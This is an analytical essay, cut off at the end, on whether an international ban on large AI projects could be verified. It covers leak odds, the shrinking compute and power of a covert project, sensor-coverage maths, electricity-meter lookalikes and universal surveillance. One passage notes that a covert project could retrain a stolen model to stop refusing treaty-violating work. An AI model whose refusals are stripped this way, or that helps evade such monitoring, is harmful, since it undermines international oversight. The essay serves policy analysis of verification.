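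A test that recognised only 60% of liars would still catch at least one member of a ten-person team 99.99% of the time, if its errors were independent. The harder problem for the monitor is testing the right people without falsely accusing thousands of others.

Lie detection is therefore better suited to checking governments than to finding unknown groups. If each side in a treaty tested 200 of the other's senior officials, a 2% false alarm rate would produce about four false accusations per side, few enough to investigate thoroughly. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a forecast from the AI Futures Project's scenario that agreements will become more stable once the technology works, because cheats will need an excuse for refusing to prove their innocence. However, an official who had never heard of a covert project could still pass the test.

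### When the staff are AI systems

AI systems could replace most of the people a monitor might interview or pay. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the capacity to slow automated AI research. According to IFP, the letter rested partly on the claim that the companies were close to fully automating that research. Scher argues that covert developers need both experts and computing until AI can do the research well enough, after which "only compute is needed". *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that if companies automated their research in secret, the risk of a leak would grow with the number of people who knew.

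Somebody must still want the project, start it and supply it, but one person is a very small source of leaks. If the founder is the only insider, the chance of catching a one-year project through a leak is just the founder's chance of talking that year. For that chance to reach 99.99%, the founder would have to be practically certain to confess.

The reply is stronger if it includes people outside the project. A founder who works alone may still have a landlord, an electrician, a chip supplier and a family. If 30 such people each had a 1% chance of reporting something, the chance of at least one report would be 26%, or 79% if each had a 5% chance. But these people would know much less than an insider, and would send similar reports about many innocent customers. Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, made bombs alone for more than 17 years and killed three people before his brother recognised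 his ideas and phrasing in a manifesto published in newspapers. The brother's tip led the FBI to arrest him in 1996.

AI models working on a secret project might also refuse to help. Scher and Thiergart propose agreements that AI models will not help anyone violate international treaties. Scher also says that intensive monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Both ideas work best for models running on supervised chips. A project with its own hardware and a stolen model could try to train the model to stop refusing.

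Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more important, even though it will do much of the spying. Once every government has excellent sensors and software, a well-placed source can give one government an advantage over the others. AI can also flood a monitor with fakes. If a government generated ten false phone calls for every real one, intercepting them would be of little use without an insider who knew which were real. He adds that many people who work on AI have doubts about it, which could make them willing to talk.

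This argument is about how valuable a source is, not how easy one is to find. Mulligan concedes that human intelligence as a whole becomes less valuable as fewer people can access the secrets. He also expects cameras, drones and pattern recognition to make it much harder for intelligence officers to meet their sources unobserved. Dense monitoring could therefore help a government that enforced the ban find private projects, but it could also help a government that broke the ban catch people who tried to report it.

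## How quickly does the smallest dangerous project shrink?

A covert AI project needs power for its machines even if it employs very few people, and how much power depends on how much computation the banned system takes. The computation required has been falling fast as researchers find better methods, and new chips also do more per joule. A monitor that can find the smallest dangerous project this year may be unable to find the smallest one in five years.

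### Power, computation and time

Let C be the computation a project needs, in FLOP, E the useful operations its facility performs per joule, and D the project's duration in seconds. A watt is one joule per second, so the average power is

P = C / (E × D).

Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about two and a half times what DeepSeek-R1 took. This round number is only illustrative, because nobody knows how much training compute makes a system dangerous.

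For E, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, but this figure covers only the chip, running at full speed. According to Pilz and colleagues, the whole Colossus site could perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 300 megawatts, or 6.7 × 10¹¹ per joule. Training runs typically reach about 40% of maximum speed, which lowers the figure to 2.7 × 10¹¹. If E is rounded to 3 × 10¹¹ and D is one year, the project needs about one megawatt, or roughly 800 H100s.

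A small team might do worse than 40%. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, keeping chips busy takes a lot of work as they get faster and more of them have to run together. Experiments also add to C. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. A team that needed experiments in the same proportion would draw 10 megawatts, but one that copied a published recipe might need few experiments.

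The project needs a fixed amount of energy, C/E, here about 9 gigawatt-hours, so a team can halve its power by taking twice as long. If the discovery rate h were proportional to power, the detection probability would not change, because it depends only on hD, and h would halve as the duration D doubled. Slowing down makes the project harder to catch only if h falls faster than power does, which probably happens once a facility is small enough to pass for an ordinary business.

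### More computation per joule and per dollar

Pilz and colleagues reported that operations per joule grew 1.34-fold a year in the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 1.25 to 1.43. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a similar rate for AI hardware, roughly 1.4. Pilz and colleagues also report that performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, partly because chips drew more power. This higher rate matters for a chip registry, which tracks chips rather than power. After five years at these rates, the one-megawatt project would still need about 245 kilowatts but only 76 chips of the latest kind.

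Prices have fallen a little faster than energy use. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* shows that the ratio was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, 800 H100s cost about $21 million. Five more years of the trend would reduce the cost of the same performance to $2.8 million.

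Hardware improvements alone would take 24 years to cut the project's power use from a megawatt to a kilowatt, and ordinary silicon would probably reach its physical limit first, at around five kilowatts. A ban could also stop this trend fairly directly, because so few factories make advanced chips.

### Less computation for the same result

Better methods reduce C itself. For the best-known estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their 2024 finding that the computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is usually rounded to a threefold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text.

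Most later estimates are higher and even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less training. It found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind the threefold estimate now guesses that, with later stages of training included, the figure is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

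Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up, though these figures tend to mix the two. Frontier progress is how much improved methods help the leading developer do something new, and catch-up is how quickly the cost of repeating it falls afterwards. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the feat is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It would help a covert project reproduce an existing system, but not build something that nobody had yet built.

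For each score on a set of benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached it with the least training computation, and fitted a line to show how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. Averaging the lines gives a reduction of 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on the method. Neither average deserves much trust, because the results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter on the post also objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and that newer models do more of their computing when people use them, which training computation doesn't include. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

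### Gains that appear only at large scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training methods became ten times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look that different. One explanation is that some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Others, taken from the literature, contributed less than another factor of ten. The total is under 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the same years.

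Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the missing gains could come from scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. Epoch AI reads the results as showing that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. By extending the trend to the budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as efficiency improving 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

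This is less reassuring for a monitor than it sounds, because "small" here means experiments of up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can do in under an hour. A project of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten million times larger, so it would get the large-scale gains even if it fit in a single rented building. The slower rate would apply only after C had fallen a very long way.

The result casts doubt on the historical trend in another way. Suppose developers train larger models every year with the same method. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as models grow, but it doesn't grow at all relative to the method they already use. A covert team that already has a Transformer gains nothing from the LSTM's growing disadvantage. Part of the measured threefold trend may therefore come from growing budgets, and that part would not shrink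 the smallest dangerous project.

Cunningham and colleagues, however, note that the training needed to match GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, became 700 times cheaper between 2019 and 2026 through better methods alone. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed level of ability that is now very modest. The study by Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolates across several orders of magnitude and includes no experiments on training data.

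Small projects may gain most from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The paper suggests that careful data selection may matter more for small models because they have less room for useless material. If so, this partly offsets the advantage that new designs give large models.

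### From a megawatt to a kilowatt

If E grows by a factor g each year and C shrinks by a factor a, the power of the minimum project falls from P₀ to P₁ in

t = ln(P₀/P₁) / ln(g × a)

years. With g at 1.34 and a at 3, power falls about fourfold a year, and one megawatt becomes one kilowatt in five years. A kilowatt is less than an average American household draws. If a ban slowed the combined rate to 1.26, a halving every three years, the same reduction would take 30 years. Both are illustrations of compound growth and should not be read as forecasts.

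| Yearly reduction in C | Where the rate comes from | Years from 1 MW to 1 kW |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only hardware improves | 24 |
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 10 |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 6 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate | 5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | Scher's best guess for catch-up | 2.1 |

All the rows assume that hardware improves 1.34-fold a year. Varying that rate across its confidence range moves the five-year figure by only about three months either way. Varying the algorithmic rate across Epoch AI's 80% range, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, moves it from seven years to less than two. If hardware stopped improving but algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, the kilowatt project would come only 16 months later. The results therefore depend most on how fast algorithms would improve under the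 ban, which is also the assumption with the least evidence.

An error in C matters much more when progress is slow. If the dangerous system takes ten times as much computation as assumed, the kilowatt project becomes possible 1.7 years later at the fourfold rate and ten years later at the 1.26-fold rate.

Slower progress also makes each project easier to catch, because it favors longer projects. A team with a fixed power supply and a deadline may have to keep the chips and methods it starts with. Starting earlier then gives it more time to compute, but waiting gives it better chips and methods. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year, the team gets the most done by starting 1/ln r years before the deadline. That is about nine months when efficiency grows fourfold a year and 4.3 years when it grows 1.26-fold. If each project faces a discovery rate of one per year, the monitor would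 catch 51% of the short projects and 99% of the long ones.

### The case that control must keep tightening

In a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett used Carlsmith's estimate of the computation in a human brain to argue that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million at the time. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, continued hardware progress could cancel the increase within about a decade.

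Better algorithms would reduce the cost further, and Barnett thought they came mostly from small-scale work, such as laboratory experiments and ideas that researchers post online. Preventing them would mean policing what people write as well as what they build. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this uncertain.

Scher and Thiergart, who want such agreements, also list progress in algorithms among the core problems of verification, and they think governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. The argument's arithmetic is sound, because any steady rate of shrinkage will eventually bring the minimum project below any fixed detection limit, unless it reaches a physical limit first. But if a thousandfold reduction took 30 years, a government could adjust its monitoring once a decade, whereas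 if it took five, the government would barely finish installing one system before it needed the next.

### Research with less computing

Barnett's argument assumes that progress continues under the ban. Past progress took place in a fast-growing industry. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If new methods depend on that growth, a ban on large training runs would also slow the discovery of methods that make such runs unnecessary. Gundlach and colleagues point out that improvements that matter only at large scale can look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers without big computers might not recognise them. A University of Chicago team writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of computing to develop and validate.

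In *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, the AI Futures Project estimates this effect as a sixfold slowdown for a tenfold cut in computing. The post considers an AI company that loses nine-tenths of its computing, with equal cuts to experiments, automated researchers and training. In its model, the company's capability grows each year by the computing it spends on training multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Immediately after the cut, capability grows at a tenth of the previous rate. Growth then partly recovers because the company still has its existing models and its software continues to improve. It settles at the rate of software progress, which is lower than before because the company has less computing for experiments.

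The slowdown is closer to fivefold if the cut comes a couple of years before AI can automate coding. The modellers polled AI researchers to estimate a key input, how strongly software progress depends on experiments. They also assume the company never has to restart a training run from scratch, so the real slowdown might be somewhat larger.

Under a ban, slowing a threefold yearly improvement by a factor of six would leave a 1.2-fold improvement a year. If hardware also stood still, the smallest dangerous project would take 38 years to shrink from a megawatt to a kilowatt, or between 22 and 50 years across the slowdown estimate's 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The 1.26-fold rate corresponds to a slowdown of just under five, so it is a reasonable guess for a ban that cuts research computing tenfold and stops hardware progress. If methods are really improving tenfold a year, the same sixfold slowdown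 means the shrinkage would take only 18 years. A strict ban would presumably cut computing by far more than tenfold, and many researchers would leave the field, but nobody has tested whether the model still holds that far from the conditions it describes.

Some kinds of progress need little computing. The 12-fold gain in the data experiment came from runs that a single H100 could finish in about seven hours. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that automated researchers could find many such improvements by trying them. Epoch AI adds that AI capabilities had recently improved over a year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if most of the gains come from scale.

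Existing AI models could help with this work too. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise on an index of AI capability has made AI research about 9% more productive. At 15%, progress would accelerate even without any growth in computing or staff. A ban that held models at their present level would stop better models from speeding up research further, but people could still use existing models as research assistants.

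Slowing progress may only delay the point at which a small project becomes dangerous. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with small budgets and finds that they catch up with the frontier in the long run unless shared progress falls to zero, though secrecy can delay this considerably. *Plan A* calls for research into how to encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, which would help lawful projects but not covert ones. Such algorithms would be of little use under a permanent ban, because there would be no large lawful projects to benefit from them.

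### A danger level that moves

In the formula, C is the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability, but the level that counts as dangerous depends on the world's defences. A model that can find flaws in software is less of a threat once people have repaired most of them. If better defences doubled the computation needed for a dangerous system every three years, they would cancel shrinkage of 1.26-fold a year. To cancel fourfold shrinkage a year, they would have to quadruple the computation needed every year, which seems very unlikely to last.

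The level could also fall. Under a permanent ban the rest of the world stops advancing, so a modest system might give its owner an advantage that it would not give in a race. Developers can also get more from a model by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much from this as they would have from ten times the pretraining, though they cost much more to run. A covert project could train a smaller system and spend more on running it, so C has to include both training and running.

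### Released models and published ideas

Governments cannot take back what people have already copied. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If a ban began now, covert teams would start with models not far behind the best. They would also have the public recipes and text collections that the data experiment used, and therefore most of the gains it measured.

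How much a covert team gains from copying existing models depends on whether anyone has built a dangerous system before the ban starts. Training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which researchers call distillation, can take very little computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities for 3% of the computation used to train the original. But distillation only reproduces abilities that the larger model already has. If no existing model is dangerous, a covert team still has to develop the missing abilities without a leader to copy, and the very high catch-up rates don't apply to that step.

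If a dangerous model has already leaked, C is only the computation needed to run it, which is also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. It attributed about a threefold annual drop to better algorithms and the rest to competition and cheaper hardware. A ban could remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, but people would still know the existing algorithms.

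## How much more surveillance does a smaller project require?

As the minimum project shrinks, a monitor that relies on external sensing needs more surveillance for two reasons. The project's trace gets weaker, so the sensors have to be closer together. The project also resembles more lawful sites, so the monitor has more sites to check.

### Covering the land

A sensor that can detect a project up to a distance r away covers a circle of area πr². Covering an area A therefore takes about

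N = A / (πr²)

sensors. Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so N is about 470,000 if the range is 10 kilometres and 4.7 billion if it is 100 metres. Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, so even the best regular grid needs 21% more than this.

Random placement is much less efficient. Liu, Dousse and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Coverage of Mobile Sensor Networks*, show that sensors with range r, scattered at random with an average of λ per unit of area, cover a share 1 − exp(−λπr²) of the ground. By that formula, 470,000 sensors with a range of 10 kilometres would cover 63% of Earth's land, and covering 99.99% would take 9.2 times as many. These figures are approximations because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the area a real sensor covers is rarely a circle.

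The range depends on how strong the trace is. If it spreads evenly in all directions and the sensor needs an intensity of at least s, a source of power P is detectable up to r = √(P/4πs). Putting this into the first formula gives

N = 4As / P.

The number of sensors needed is therefore inversely proportional to the project's power. If 470,000 sensors were enough to find a one-megawatt project, finding a one-kilowatt project would take 470 million, each with a range of 316 metres.

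The monitor could instead measure for longer, but noise falls only with the square root of the measuring time. A trace a thousandth as strong therefore takes a million times as long to detect from the same distance, so a one-minute measurement would take almost two years.

### Air, water and walls

Few traces follow the inverse-square law exactly. Suppose the air also absorbs part of the trace, reducing it to 37% of its strength every two kilometres. A sensor that could detect the megawatt project from 10 kilometres now has a range of 3.8 kilometres, and covering the land takes 3.2 million sensors instead of 470,000. For the kilowatt project, the range falls only from 316 to 294 metres, because the trace has less air to cross. Absorption therefore makes large projects much harder to detect but hardly affects small ones.

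Traces that carry a long way behave in the opposite way. Sound in shallow water fades more slowly than the inverse-square law implies, so making a source quieter reduces its range by more than that law would predict. In the undersea data centre example, a single pod had about a hundredth of the cluster's power and a twentieth of its range, so the monitor would need about 400 times as many microphones.

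If a plume of gas drifting downwind can spread both sideways and upwards, the area where it is detectable shrinks in proportion to emissions. If a layer of warm air stops the plume from rising, the area shrinks with the square of emissions. In the simulations of krypton-85 from secret plutonium plants, cutting the rate of work 52-fold made the detectable plume about 140 times smaller, which falls between these two cases.

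| How the trace spreads | Extra sensors for a project 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|
| Evenly, with absorption as above | 170 times as many |
| Evenly, without absorption | 1,000 times |
| Krypton-85 plume, extending the simulated trend | About 6,000 times |
| Sound in shallow water | 10,000 times |
| Gas under a low ceiling of warm air | 1 million times |

If walls let through only 1% of a trace, the monitor needs 100 times as many outdoor sensors, whatever the size of the project. Once a sensor's range is shorter than the distance from the street to the machine, adding outdoor sensors does not help. The monitor then needs sensors inside buildings, and the number required depends on how many buildings there are rather than on the area.

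A monitor could use satellites to watch empty land, since they can at least detect new buildings. Built-up areas occupy only about 1% of the world's land, but covering them would take about 47 million sensors with a range of 100 metres. Each sensor would have roughly a hundred people within range, along with their ovens, heaters and computers.

### Sensors that move

A moving sensor can search far more ground than a fixed one. A drone with range r and speed v sweeps a strip 2r wide, so it searches an area of 2rv per unit of time. Liu and colleagues prove that if many sensors travel in straight lines in random directions, the average time until one of them passes a stationary target is 1/(2λrv), so the discovery rate h is 2λrv. The mathematician Bernard Koopman derived a similar result during the Second World War while working on the US Navy's searches for submarines.

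Searching an area A at a discovery rate of h takes

N = hA / (2rv)

sensors. Catching 99.99% of one-year projects requires a discovery rate of 9.2 a year. If drones had a range of 100 metres and flew at 50 kilometres an hour around the clock, about 16,000 of them could achieve this over all the world's land, compared with 4.7 billion fixed sensors. Their number also grows more slowly, because it depends on r instead of r². A thousandfold fall in the project's power would require only 32 times as many drones.

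However, the 16,000 drones would leave each place unwatched nearly all the time. A drone would pass a given building about once every 40 days and stay within range for at most 14 seconds. That might be long enough to photograph a cooling tower, but measuring a weak trace takes longer.

Liu and colleagues also consider sensors that must stay within range of a target for a time t, such as some radiation, chemical and biological sensors. Flying faster covers more ground, but the sensor misses more of the targets it passes. The best speed is √2 × r/t, which requires hAt/(2r²) sensors. This number again rises in inverse proportion to the project's power, so the advantage of slower growth disappears.

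If each measurement took one minute, the search would need 130,000 drones flying at 8.5 kilometres an hour. If it took an hour, the search would need 7.8 million. In the earlier example of a machine in a home, the home's electricity meter needed 34 days of readings. If a moving sensor needed that long in each place, the search would require 6.4 billion sensors, more than a fixed grid would. Patrols are therefore much better suited to finding things that a nearby sensor can detect quickly than things that take a long time to measure.

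### More lawful sites at every step down

A sensor close enough to measure a site's trace may still not show whether the site is lawful. The number of lawful sites that resemble a project depends on the project's size, and electricity companies' customer records give a good idea of that number.

*Observatoire des marchés de détail troisième trimestre 2023*, a report by France's energy regulator, CRE, sorts sites by subscribed power, the most a customer's contract allows it to draw. *電力取引の状況（令和８年２月分）* (2026), the Japanese regulator's report on electricity sales in February 2026, groups contracts by voltage. Large customers connect at higher voltages, so this also roughly sorts them by size. Dividing each group's consumption by its number of customers gives the average draw per customer.

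| Customers | Number | Average draw |
|---|---|---|
| France, businesses with 250 kW or more | 48,000 | 400 kW |
| France, businesses with 36 to 250 kW | 490,000 | 13 kW |
| France, smaller businesses | 4.8 million | 0.9 kW |
| France, homes | 34.35 million | 0.5 kW |
| Japan, extra-high voltage | 11,731 | 2.1 MW |
| Japan, high voltage | 848,076 | 43 kW |
| Japan, low voltage | 89.4 million | 0.6 kW |

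Lowering the French threshold from 250 to 36 kilowatts, a factor of seven, raises the number of sites above it elevenfold, to 538,000. In Japan, high-voltage customers outnumber extra-high-voltage customers 72 to 1 and on average draw about a fiftieth as much power. In both countries, the number of customers rises somewhat faster than their power falls. Many of these customers would be poor lookalikes for a secret project because their use drops at night or at weekends, but the records give no reason to expect the share with a steady load to fall fast enough to offset the growth in numbers.

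If a test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites, it would produce 480 false alarms among France's largest business customers, about 5,400 among those with 36 kilowatts or more, and 397,000 among all 39.7 million sites. An inspector who visited two sites a day for 200 days a year would check 400, so about 1,000 inspectors, a small force for a country of France's size, could check even all 397,000 in a year.

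Visits would therefore be affordable if the monitor ran the test once a year. If it ran the test every month and each run flagged a new 1% of sites, it would need about 12,000 inspectors, which it could probably also afford. But it can't count on a test that flags only 1% of innocent sites and still catches nearly every project, because this accuracy is much harder to achieve as the project approaches the size of a household.

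### The power of one home

The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2022, an average draw of 1.2 kilowatts, according to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024). The average was 1.7 kilowatts in Louisiana and 0.7 in Hawaii, a difference nearly as large as the national average. Southern households rely more on air conditioning, and more of them heat with electricity, according to EIA's *Energy use in homes*.

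The meter doesn't record all electricity use either. Hawaiian households bought an average of 6,446 kilowatt-hours in 2020 but consumed an estimated 7,976, largely because many of them have solar panels.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that innocent homes' long-run averages vary by about 0.75 kilowatts around the level that the monitor expects, in a bell curve. If the monitor will accept only one false alarm in 3.5 million homes, even unlimited readings give it these chances of finding a machine that runs continuously:

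| Machine's power | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 6.5 kW | 99.99% |
| 3.75 kW | 50% |
| 1.5 kW | 0.1% |

Making the machine about four times smaller turns an almost perfect test into an almost useless one. If the minimum project's power fell fourfold a year, that reduction would take about a year. If it fell 1.26-fold a year, the reduction would take a little over six. Real homes would be harder to monitor, because saunas, electric cars and large aquariums make high power use more common than a bell curve implies.

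To catch 99.99% of the 1.5-kilowatt machines, the monitor would have to lower its threshold for suspicion so far that it also flagged 96% of innocent homes, or about 33 million in a country with as many homes as France. Using the meter readings would then be little better than inspecting every home.

A small enough project requires a different kind of surveillance. When a project uses much more power than a household, better external sensing shortens the list of places to inspect. Near 1.2 kilowatts, the list includes nearly every household, and power and heat no longer help narrow it. A tip or a purchase record might still point to one address, but somebody would have to go inside to check. Without such a lead, only monitoring inside buildings can distinguish the project from its neighbours.

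The cost of internal monitoring depends on how many rooms, chips or people there are to monitor. It is very high from the start, but it doesn't keep rising as projects shrink, because a camera that covers a room costs the same whether the machine inside draws a kilowatt or ten watts.

If outdoor heat sensors have a range of less than about 77 metres, covering the world's land takes more than eight billion of them, so putting a recorder on every person would take fewer devices. At Bostrom's estimate of $140 per person, the recorders would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. They would observe what people do, which the heat sensors could not, but would miss a machine that ran unattended in a room nobody entered.

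### Keeping the budget level

If a monitor has N sensors and each costs c a year to buy, install and run, its annual spending is Nc. Spending stays level only if c falls by the same factor as N rises. Suppose the number of sensors is inversely proportional to the project's power. If that power shrinks fourfold a year, the cost per sensor must fall by 75% a year. If it shrinks 1.26-fold a year, a fall of 21% is enough.

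Sensor prices have fallen far more slowly than 75% a year. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2014 that the average price of a sensor had dropped from $1.30 to 60 cents in ten years, or about 7% a year. Sequencing a human genome is one of the measurements whose cost has fallen fastest, from roughly $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, or 44% a year. Neither figure includes the cost of sending someone to install and repair the equipment.

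Computing equipment is in between. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost 1.9-fold, so a given amount of performance became about 24% cheaper each year. Sensors also contain chips and may share some of that improvement. If their cost fell by the same 24%, a monitor could slightly outpace the slower rate of shrinkage.

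The cost of monitoring therefore depends heavily on how quickly the minimum project shrinks. If it shrinks from a megawatt to a kilowatt, the number of sensors needed rises about a thousandfold. With the cost per sensor falling 24% a year, total spending would be about 250 times as high at the end if the change took five years. If it took 30 years, spending would fall to about a quarter of its original level, provided costs kept falling that long.

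Inspectors' wages don't fall the way electronics prices do, so to keep the number of visits level as lookalikes multiply, the monitor has to reduce its false alarm rate. A monitor that began with France's 48,000 largest business customers and a 1% false alarm rate would need a rate of 0.0012% to cover every site in the country with the same staff. At that rate, the monitor in the bell-curve example could still catch nearly all 6.5-kilowatt machines, but it would fall far short of that for 1.5-kilowatt ones.

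### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog model what happens when the technology for hiding nuclear programmes improves faster than the technology for finding them. Their concealment index, P, starts at 20, and their detection index, D, starts at 50. Concealment grows quickly at first and then levels off towards 120. They expect commercial demand to drive this growth, since an AI model that companies buy for ordinary engineering may also help with a weapon. Detection rises in steps, to 55 in year 3 and 59 in year 7, because governments have usually upgraded their monitoring after a crisis.

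The chance of detecting an attempt depends on the gap between the two indices:

d = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4(P − D))).

The 0.1 is a floor that keeps the chance of discovery at 10% or more, however good the concealment gets. The curve is otherwise steep, with d at 98% when detection is ten points ahead of concealment, 55% when the two are level, and 12% when detection is ten points behind. The household example gives some independent support for this shape, since a modest reduction in size took the detection probability from almost one to almost zero.

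With such a steep curve, nearly all the escapes happen after concealment overtakes detection, when about 90% of attempts succeed. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year, so the expected number of escapes is close to

0.05 × 0.9 × (years after concealment overtakes detection).

In the slowest scenario, the overtaking comes after 6.27 years, leaving 3.73 years of the decade. The expected number of escapes is then 0.17, which matches the published result, and the chance of at least one is 16%.

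They also try two scenarios in which AI improves faster, and a version of each in which governments invest heavily in detection early on. The investment brings three larger upgrades, in years 1, 3 and 6, which raise the detection index to 82 and make the curve steeper still. Solving their equations for the year of overtaking shows why the results differ so much:

| Initial doubling time of concealment | Year of overtaking | Escapes in ten years | Year of overtaking with early investment | Escapes with early investment |
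|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 | 0.17 | 10.3 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 4.4 | 0.26 | 7.2 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.1 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.39 |

With early investment, concealment overtakes detection four years later in the slowest scenario, almost three years later in the middle one and about four months later in the fastest. Allison and Herzog conclude that the investment nearly eliminates the risk in the slowest scenario, and over ten years it does. But by their equations, concealment would still overtake detection about four months after the decade ends unless governments upgraded again, so a permanent ban would require repeated investment.

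In another version, Allison and Herzog also allow weak detection to raise the attempt rate up to fourfold. The fastest scenario then produces 1.44 expected escapes in ten years, or a 76% chance of at least one. Early investment reduces the expected number of escapes to 0.90. They suggest that in such a world, governments would gain more from restricting the technology that helps hide projects, or from giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

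Allison and Herzog call their index a heuristic and chose its starting values, ceiling and steps because they seemed plausible, so none of these figures is a measurement. They say they set the curve's steepness to match a 90% detection goal. But at the starting gap of 30 points, the formula implies that the monitor misses only about one attempt in 180,000, which is hard to reconcile with the secret programmes that stayed hidden for five to 17 years. If the monitor missed one attempt in ten until it was overtaken, the slowest scenario would have about 0.20 expected escapes instead of 0.17.

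The paper also contains two slips. Equation 2, the first version of the detection curve, has the opposite sign to equation 5, the later version given above, so it would make detection more likely as concealment improved. Equation 5 fits the argument and the published results, although an appendix repeats the sign of equation 2. Allison and Herzog also write that raising the floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. By their formula, the share of attempts that escape after the overtaking would fall only from 90% to 85%, a reduction of about 6%.

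## Can AI analysis make it workable to monitor everyone?

Monitoring people indoors produces far more recordings than human guards could watch. If each guard could follow ten people at once for eight hours a day, watching eight billion people around the clock would take 2.4 billion guards. AI can now do most of that watching, but it can only analyze what the sensors record.

### The freedom tag

In the system Bostrom sketches, everyone wears a recorder around the neck called a "freedom tag", a name he chose for its Orwellian sound. The tag continuously uploads sound and video, and software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. When something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or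 a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.

The tag would record what its wearer types and what appears on the screen, so encrypting messages would not hide them from it. Bostrom finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing technology could already contain a considerable share of the dangers individuals might pose. He says this depends on how long a dangerous act takes, how visible its steps are, and whether they look different from lawful behaviour.

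His $140 is a hypothetical cost of monitoring one person for a year, not the price of a tag or a forecast. He writes that at about that cost per person, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. At market exchange rates, the share was closer to 1.2% when the paper appeared in 2019. It is now just under 1%, because the world economy has grown to roughly $120 trillion.

### What it would cost in 2026

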